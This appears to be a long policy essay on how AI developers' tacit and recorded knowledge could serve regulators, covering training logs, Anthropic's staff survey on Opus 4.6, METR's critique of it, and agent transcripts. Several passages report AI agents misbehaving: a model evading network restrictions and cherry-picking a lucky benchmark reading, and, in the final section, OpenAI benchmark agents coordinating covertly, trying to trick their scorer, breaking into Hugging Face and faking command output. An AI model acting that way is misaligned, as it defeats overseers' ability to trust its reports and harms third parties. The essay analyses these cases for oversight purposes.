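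Shorter accounts leave out more of this. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a condensed version, reports persistent spikes at around step 70,000, but the team had first tried to suppress them more than 13,000 steps earlier.

### Reinforcement learning and the decision to stop

After the main run, developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. Software logs the model's reward at each step. A rising reward may mean that the model is getting better at the task, or that it has learned to get a high score from the scoring program without doing the task. Somebody has to read the model's output to find out which, and there is far too much text to read all of it.

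Little has been published about the training that follows a model's main run. OPT-175B's logbook covers only the main run, and Marin had not yet applied reinforcement learning to its 32-billion-parameter model when it published the retrospective. Hugging Face did train SmolLM3 further, and its staff found it essential to chat with intermediate checkpoints, which they call "vibe testing". By doing so, they discovered that faulty code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) from the training text.

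Developers often decide in advance when a training run will stop, based on their budget. Hugging Face had 384 GPUs for roughly a month, enough to train on 11 trillion tokens, so it planned for that many.

The Marin team had to decide whether to keep the last phase of a training run it had already completed. In that phase, the team had lowered the learning rate and added better data. The resulting model was strong overall, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model when the team used the standard format. The score was low because questions from the test had leaked into the training data. A leak like this would normally raise the score, but the leaked copies used a different layout and made the model worse at the standard one. The team had already changed its code to exclude the file, but an old copy was still on its machines.

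The same phase also had a second fault, in how the software shuffled the data. Marin discarded 32,000 steps and reran the phase with cleaner data and better shuffling. The team had noticed the leak because the score was absurdly low. If the layouts had matched, the score would have been high, and the team would have had much less reason to look.

### Research taste

AI researchers often credit good work to "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running and which results to believe. Hugging Face tells its readers to learn what is worth testing as well as how to test it, because a perfect trial of an irrelevant choice wastes as much computing as a sloppy trial of an important one. It suggests asking whether any proposed change will help the intended use and whether it will improve the training. Both questions are sensible, but an enthusiast could answer yes to them for almost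 any idea.

According to Hugging Face's training playbook, a team improves most by training often. It says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year, and names Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. The knowledge gained this way sounds strictly tacit. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write the playbook, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper. But the playbook is very long and full of such decisions, so he presumably thinks that people can write many of them down.

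Some of what passes for taste can also be written as a forecast that others can check. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the project published a predicted loss of 2.252 before it began training a model with 129 billion parameters. The run finished about a month later with a lower loss than predicted. The method relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that teams fit to smaller runs. Loss follows these formulas rather smoothly, but dangerous skills may not, so a team's success at predicting loss is weak evidence that it can predict what its model will be able to do.

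### Failed experiments

Marin is unusual here too because it records every step of its work, including failed experiments. Nobody appears to have published a count of the failed experiments in frontier developers' files, but the number must be large if Hugging Face needed over 100 trials for one small model.

When these results stay hidden, other people repeat the same failed approaches, as the British laser builders did with their electrodes. More importantly for a regulator, nobody can then judge a success properly, because that requires knowing how many attempts came before it.

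Suppose a company tries 20 fixes to stop its model from giving dangerous advice, and none of them works. Its test wrongly passes a useless fix 5 percent of the time, a common standard in science. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fix passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The company can publish an accurate report on the fix that passed, but a reader who hears only of that fix will think the chance of a fluke was only 5 percent.

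Even if one of the 20 fixes works and the test detects it four times in five, the company should expect 0.8 true successes and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones. More than half of the expected successes are still false.

A reader who knew that there had been 20 attempts could correct for them. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so each fix has to pass at 0.25 percent and the chance of any false success falls back to about 5 percent. A regulator who doesn't know the number can get the same protection by having somebody test the winning fix again on fresh data, because a useless fix passes two independent tests only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. This fails if the company keeps retesting until it gets the answer it wants.

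A fix found after several attempts is most likely to be a fluke when effects are small and tests are noisy. Hugging Face avoided one benchmark for its base models because repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the scores. Marin tried five other remedies before QK-norm, but QK-norm's success is hard to call a fluke because the spikes disappeared entirely. A safety fix that cuts a bad behaviour from 4 percent of answers to 3 percent would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

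In the four-way sort, a failed trial with a saved log is withheld knowledge, which a legal rule could in principle require companies to disclose. An idea that a team dropped in conversation is unrecorded knowledge. When AI agents run the trials, they may make far more than 20 attempts, but each attempt should at least leave a log.

### Does the open-weight lag show that know-how travels?

If this know-how were hard to transfer, companies without it ought to fall far behind. The obvious test is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through their developers' own services or partners, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Marin points out that most open-weight developers do not release their training data or code, so publishing a model's parameters does not disclose how its developer made it.

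In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

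The true gap between open and closed models is probably wider than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models also look worse on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in hacking (October).

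Government testers have found a similar lag. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

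Half a year is a short time for something that companies guard closely. One possible reason is that staff carry the know-how from one company to another, which is how the TEA laser spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that talent and distillation help Chinese and open-model companies compete with much richer rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The know-how explanation is plausible but largely untested, because there appear to be no public figures on how many people have moved from closed developers to open-weight ones.

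Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that distillation accounts for only part of the strength of Chinese models, because Chinese companies also have excellent researchers and strong base models. It says distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch to the frontier. A company that distils a model acquires some of its abilities without learning how the original developer produced them. To the extent that distillation explains the lag between Chinese models and the frontier, the lag is not evidence of whether know-how spreads.

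Rivals may also work things out for themselves. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 did not fully close the gap, but DeepSeek, like the physicists at Livermore, knew its goal was achievable.

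Published recipes also help. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese company Moonshot started its Kimi K2 model from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and so inherited what others had learned about that architecture, including fixes for problems Moonshot never faced itself.

All of these routes probably play a part, and nobody has separated their effects. R1 is fairly good evidence that capable outsiders can rediscover in months much of what a closed developer knows, which counts against any strong claim that frontier capability depends on skills people can acquire only inside two or three companies. But the companies that caught up had training teams, thousands of chips and a commercial reason to keep trying, whereas a regulator has none of these and wants to know something different.

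Catching up in capability is even weaker evidence that a company understands the risks. Rivals can see each other's benchmark scores and work towards them, but there is no public record of failed safety fixes. A company that distils a closed model gets its answers but not the developer's internal records, such as a memo about a checkpoint that gave too much help with chemistry. Some of that knowledge concerns only one model and would be useless to the company anyway. Some would be valuable, such as how to test properly for dangerous chemistry skills, and a newcomer has to buy it, rediscover it or do without.

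The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk does not yet seem to cover open-source models. Regulators can download and test open-weight models without asking anybody, but the people who trained them may be in another country and under no duty to answer questions. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, what a closed developer's staff now know about their newest model's hacking skills will soon apply to a model that anyone can run. The best time to ask those staff is before such a model is released.

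## What staff learn by using their models, and how it becomes evidence

Staff keep learning about a model by working with it after it is trained. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026. Its engineers had been using the model for six weeks when the company published its findings on 7 April. Anthropic gave only selected partners access, so most outsiders could not try the model themselves.

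Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports some of what those engineers noticed. They could give the model a coding objective, leave it for hours and come back to finished work. People who worked with it interactively often found it slow and got less out of it. Its mistakes had become subtler and took longer to check. The engineers who keep Anthropic's services running would not leave it alone with a live system, because it often mistook correlation for causation.

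Tests rarely pick up this kind of thing, because a test needs a predefined task and a way to score the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). Yet staff who worked with Opus 4.6 reported that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Both findings can be true, because researchers spend much of their week deciding what the task is.

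For Mythos Preview, Anthropic printed three failures to give readers some idea of what its staff had seen:

- A user asked for a technical tutorial and caught four separate factual errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check its facts.
- A user asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and gave a bad reason, then said no and quoted outdated documentation from memory. When the user told it to try, the interface accepted them.
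- After finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded one lucky reading as a new best, although its notes showed that the typical result was worse.

The third habit would earn the model a higher score in a test that keeps only the best run. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise these cases from internal reports of problems with Claude, and had people check the results. It chose cases that seemed representative and were easy to share, so a reader learns what a failure looks like but not how often one happens. A regulator would want to know how many of the last hundred tasks needed a person to step in.

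Transcripts can show how often a model does something, provided somebody can get through them all. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum member's selection from the same system card, quotes Anthropic's account of an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. The review found that the model occasionally got round the network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt, and someone who read 1,000 would have had about a 39 percent chance. Software can review the rest, but it mostly finds what people have thought to look for. Hugging Face's staff, for example, noticed the missing system messages only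 by chatting with their model.

### Staff impressions in print

The system card for Mythos Preview has a section of about 20 pages called "Impressions", the first that Anthropic has included. The company explained that the public usually gets to know a model by using it and sharing what it does, but would have to rely on documents for this one.

Some of Anthropic's material came from conversations in the ordinary chat interface, where staff had not tried to trick the model, and some came from internal coding work, supplemented by outside evaluation. For one part, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal Slack discussions about the model and asked it to describe its own behaviour. Different copies of the model gave consistent answers, which Anthropic summarised.

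According to the section, colleagues described brainstorming with the model as they would with another researcher. Many called it the least sycophantic model they had worked with, though it was sometimes overconfident. Its writing was dense and relied on context that readers might not have. It also tended to end conversations before the user expected.

These descriptions would help anyone about to use the model, but they are weak evidence. The card attributes observations to "some users" or "several engineers" without giving the number of people Anthropic asked or the number who disagreed. The part based on Slack is a summary of a summary, and Anthropic warns that the model's accounts of itself tend to be overly crisp. The day after publication, the company had to remove a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Opus 4.6. For a regulator, the Slack messages are withheld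 knowledge. They already exist, and reading a few hundred of them would probably be more useful than reading the section.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the section as illustration, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. But elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic gives staff experience as the main reason for one of its most important safety judgments. The card has many pages of anecdotes about the model's personality and much less about the experience behind that judgment.

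Other system cards make less use of staff reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes informal reports from pilot use alongside the results of automatic monitoring. Anthropic had run an internal survey of model use for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The next such survey, for Opus 4.6, became the main evidence for a safety decision.

### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

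Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, at that time included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks.

Anthropic had built automated tests to show that its models fell short of this threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so the tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic says it therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The survey asked whether the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

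Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. A regulator choosing whom to interview would face the same problem.

Eleven of the 16 said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic noticed that several of these five had given inconsistent answers, such as saying the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, and contacted all five. It reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gave the result as 0 of 16.

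Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, even though the staff worked at the same company and used the same model. The spread may reflect real differences between their jobs or different interpretations of the question.

Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, and it expected future models to cross the threshold soon. Ruling it out had limited practical effect, because crossing it would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied and a written explanation of how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic wrote a report of that kind anyway.

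In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a long reading of the system card, the blogger thezvi responded to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes", but added that every other company's system was worse. In a second instalment, thezvi judged that releasing the model was right but that the process behind the decision was breaking down.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its Risk Report of February 2026, to support the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed that part of the report. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the five follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared in May.

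METR's most serious complaint about the survey itself concerned the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A person who thought the chance was 1 percent would have ticked the same box as a person who thought it was 45 percent. Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result even if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45 percent, which is not very low.

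The survey's wording also favoured a "no". Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a "yes" would have supported, and its opening lines told staff that it was a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities of a human researcher that "we don't expect to see" in the model within three months. METR thought this might nudge people to understate the model's abilities, but classed it as a minor issue.

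Another minor issue was that Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries to go on, and Anthropic had good reason to query answers that contradicted each other. But correcting mistakes on one side could only lower the count, because anyone among the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite direction, or who would have become less sceptical on reflection, was still counted as a no.

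One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this person's answer as a no and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up. METR wrote a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would make the correction, and that version drops the complaint. It also drops a smaller complaint about the wording of the Risk Report. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, and the report left out "modest," which made the finding sound stronger than it was.

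Even a perfect survey would not have answered METR's two other objections. First, Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early warning for all dangerous kinds of research, without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument. Second, METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, the danger could arrive even though every respondent still truthfully answered no.

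METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use with no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field. Neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have had that record of use in February, when the company decided to release the model.

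Most of what METR found was in documents that Anthropic already had. The published system card did not show the lowest answer option, the table heading or the missing sixteenth answer. A simple duty to publish survey questions with their results would have revealed the first two, and a duty to publish the answers before and after any follow-up would have revealed the missing answer.

### What fifteen answers can show

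Suppose the 15 people who ended up answering no were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, and let *p* be the share of all such staff who would say yes. The chance that 15 random people would all say no is (1 − *p*)^15. The largest *p* that still leaves this chance at 5 percent is

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

All 15 answers were no, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, up to about 18 percent of staff may still believe that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Counting the missing answer as a no lowers this limit to 17 percent, and counting it as a yes raises it to 26 percent. If the five initial yes answers had stood, the estimate would have been 31 percent, with a range from about 11 to 59 percent.

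Anthropic chose which groups to draw on, so the sample was not random and even these figures are generous. If 60 out of 60 people said no, the limit would fall to about 5 percent. A larger survey is feasible, since METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April about their use of AI tools.

But *p* is only the share of staff who hold an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is right, and a larger sample doesn't change that. Sixteen colleagues who use the same tools and read the same Slack channels may all be wrong for the same reason, and asking 160 of them would mostly repeat the mistake.

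### Whether experienced users judge well

METR doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, based on a randomised trial it ran in 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, which then mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

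Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Finishing the tasks barely changed their minds, and they then estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. They had actually taken 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. The trial was small and the estimate of the slowdown had a wide margin of error, but the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

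METR started a second experiment later in 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and described the results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial appeared to be about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some kept the tasks where they expected it to help most out of the experiment. The first trial is therefore out of date as a measure of how much AI helps, but it is still the clearest evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed.

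The developers in the trial overrated their tools. If Anthropic's staff do the same, a "no" from them in the Opus 4.6 survey is more convincing, because even people inclined to overrate the model thought it fell short. There is some evidence that staff do overrate their models. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, they claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it looked mainly at positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

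People may still underrate what a model could do in better conditions. The survey asked what would be possible after three months of improvements that nobody had yet made, and daily use of a model with today's tools gives little basis for a guess. On the low-level code task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with the experimental one, which most respondents had presumably never used. METR was especially sceptical about this kind of judgment from people who had spent little time with the model.

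The value of staff experience as evidence depends on the question. Someone who has used a model every day for a month can report reliably that it invented a function or lost track of a codebase, because they saw it happen. Their estimate of how much time it saved them is much weaker evidence, and their forecast of what it could do with tools that don't yet exist is weaker still. The Opus 4.6 survey covered all three and weighted the forecast most heavily.

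### Better surveys

METR's recommendations would take little effort to follow. It asks for an answer option close to "very low", such as a chance below 1 percent, or for respondents to be able to enter any percentage. It also asks for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access participants had to the model and for how long. Finally, it suggests tracking other signs that might show earlier that AI is speeding up research, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

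Letting people give a percentage would also let the company check the answers later. The three months in the Opus 4.6 question ended long ago. If each of the 16 had given a number, Anthropic could now compare a person who said 2 percent with one who said 40, and do the same after each later survey to learn which staff forecast better. Like a tally of the imagined engineer's verdicts, that record would be worth more to a regulator than any single survey. With "below 50 percent" as the lowest answer, the company can compare almost nothing.

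### What the later system cards rely on

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had rewritten its policy and raised the threshold. To cross it, a model now has to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had last time, but it did not follow up, which avoids METR's objection to selective follow-ups. These five people are 28 percent of the respondents, close to the 31 percent who initially gave such answers about Opus 4.6, a much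 weaker model. The samples are too small to show whether staff opinion had changed.

The survey was now supporting evidence. Anthropic's main stated reason for its conclusion is that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, explored where it could automate that work, and found that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic calls the judgment informed but says it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

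A company could hardly say more directly that a safety decision depends on tacit knowledge. But part of the basis for the decision could clearly be put into words and hasn't been recorded. The officer spoke to particular employees, who described particular failures, and someone could write down who those employees were, what work they did and how many of them disagreed. That would leave the officer's overall judgment of what the employees said, and a regulator could at least ask what would have changed the officer's mind.

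The other evidence for Mythos Preview also depends on staff. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index and compares how fast it rose before and after a chosen date. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the date. Such an acceleration might mean that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the part it is least able to support in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Researchers have some reason to credit themselves rather than AI, so an outside reviewer might usefully ask for the working records as well.

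Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI, and the typical answer was about four times. It argues that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger. If progress grows as some fixed power of researchers' output, those figures imply a power of about 0.19 and a pace about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the true uplift were eight times, the pace would be only about 1.5 times as fast. For a fourfold uplift to double the pace, the power would have to be 0.5. The conclusion is therefore not very sensitive to errors in what staff report. It depends much more on an estimate of how output turns into progress, which staff can't learn from daily use of a model.

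Later cards rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5's AI research ability was comparable to that of Mythos 5, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview, and that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The Opus 5 card's section on AI research covers the capability index, internal measures of acceleration and task-based tests. It has no separate heading for a staff survey, though the internal measures may include one. In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research Claude leads.

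Comparing a new model with an older one saves effort, and is sensible when the new model really is weaker. But an error in judging the older model carries over to every model the company compares with it. If the judgment about the strongest model rests partly on staff experience that nobody wrote down, later system cards can look better documented than the decision they depend on.

An outside review is one way to catch such an error, as METR's was for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, again covered automated AI research. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

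## Who holds the knowledge when AI agents do the research

Engineers learn to judge training runs by watching them, and staff learn how a model tends to behave by working with it. Both kinds of learning depend on people being close to the work, but AI agents now do a large part of that work at frontier developers. An agent is a model that uses tools and works, sometimes for hours or days, without a person approving each step.

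### What the automation figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The figure counts the merged lines of code that Anthropic's software can attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative, because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code. Google has put its share at 75 percent, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to TechSpot, though the two companies may count differently.

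The share of code written by an AI agent is a poor guide to who made the decisions. Hugging Face's choice of learning rate for SmolLM3, for example, was a single number in a configuration file. If an agent had typed that file on the team's instructions, every line would have counted as the agent's work.

Anthropic's other measure, the R&D Automation Index, tries to count work instead of lines of code. The company introduced it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt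 while a person supervises.

In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The method could overstate Claude's share, because software logs everything Claude does, while an idea two researchers discuss over lunch may never reach Slack. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. For now, both companies' figures are self-reported.

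None of these figures measures how well staff understand the work that Claude leads, which matters to a regulator that plans to question them. A company could test this with little effort by picking fifty merged changes a month at random and asking the responsible engineers to explain each one without opening the agent's transcript.

### What staff stop learning

Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. But a person who spent those days on it would also have learned a good deal about how the jobs start and fail, as Hugging Face's engineers presumably did when they traced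 their slowdown to the data loader.

In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a human four years. Nobody at Anthropic has the familiarity with that code that they would have gained by making the fixes themselves.

Some staff have noticed the change. One told colleagues that they hadn't written any code in about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third described work as a "gift economy" of small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, and regretted that people now ask Claude instead. Those favours are one way that unrecorded knowledge spreads, because a colleague who comes over to fix a script may also notice a problem that nobody has mentioned.

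These are individual remarks that Anthropic selected, and other work provides better evidence. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists, after a few months of routine AI assistance, found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI than they had before. They also cite a 2026 study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. Neither study concerns frontier researchers, who may be more curious than most about why a fix worked.

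Staff who supervise agents also oversee more work than they used to. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Nobody can read eight times as much code with the same care, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews each proposed change before it merges. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

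A person may neither write a code change nor be the first to read it. Engineers who wrote code for ten years before they stopped can probably still tell when an agent's explanation sounds wrong. It is less clear how a new recruit would learn to do this.

### What a transcript keeps

An agent leaves a transcript of its instructions, the commands it ran and their results. The transcript usually also includes the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Human researchers leave no comparable record. Marin's account of its loss spikes is unusually open, but it leaves out who thought the run was doomed and why. If agents had argued over the spikes, their transcripts would include the arguments.

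Agents' transcripts help most with preserving knowledge of failed experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings for a total of 800 hours. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and finding out why might require going back to what the agents tried and rejected. The transcripts should contain all of that, including some things that perhaps no person knows.

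In the four-way sort, using agents turns unrecorded knowledge into withheld knowledge, which a regulator can demand. But the records are enormous. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checks every action before it happens. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

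If a regulator asked Anthropic's staff how their agents behave, much of the answer would therefore come from what the software had reported to them. That is fine for some questions. When Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, a model read and labeled about 400,000 sessions, and the company checked the labels against automatically logged data. It is less clear what could be used to check a label like "deceptive".

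### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 comes close to a test of whether a full record is enough. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

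About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. Around 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face hosts other people's models and data and also trains its own models.

The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and few regulators could expect to get more written evidence than that.

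They could not read it all. At one minute per item, 70,000 items take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read 15 percent of the items if they skipped the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was only one million, they would total about a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years.

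A minute per message is also optimistic, because the messages were strings of abbreviations. The team at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. One agent asked another to find a way to "bind" a "forge", and METR admits it doesn't know what that means. This is skill-dependent knowledge, and there may be no human with the skill to read it, even at OpenAI.

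### How complete the record was

For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. The true share they could trace was plausibly anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, so they probably lacked most of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and put the share at roughly 30 percent.

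OpenAI then invited the team back and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. Any regulator could copy this check by taking a random sample from one record and looking it up in a second.

The larger set also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had worked out how to fake the output of their own commands, so transcripts could show things that had not happened. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked output. The investigators would have missed this if they had stopped after the second visit.

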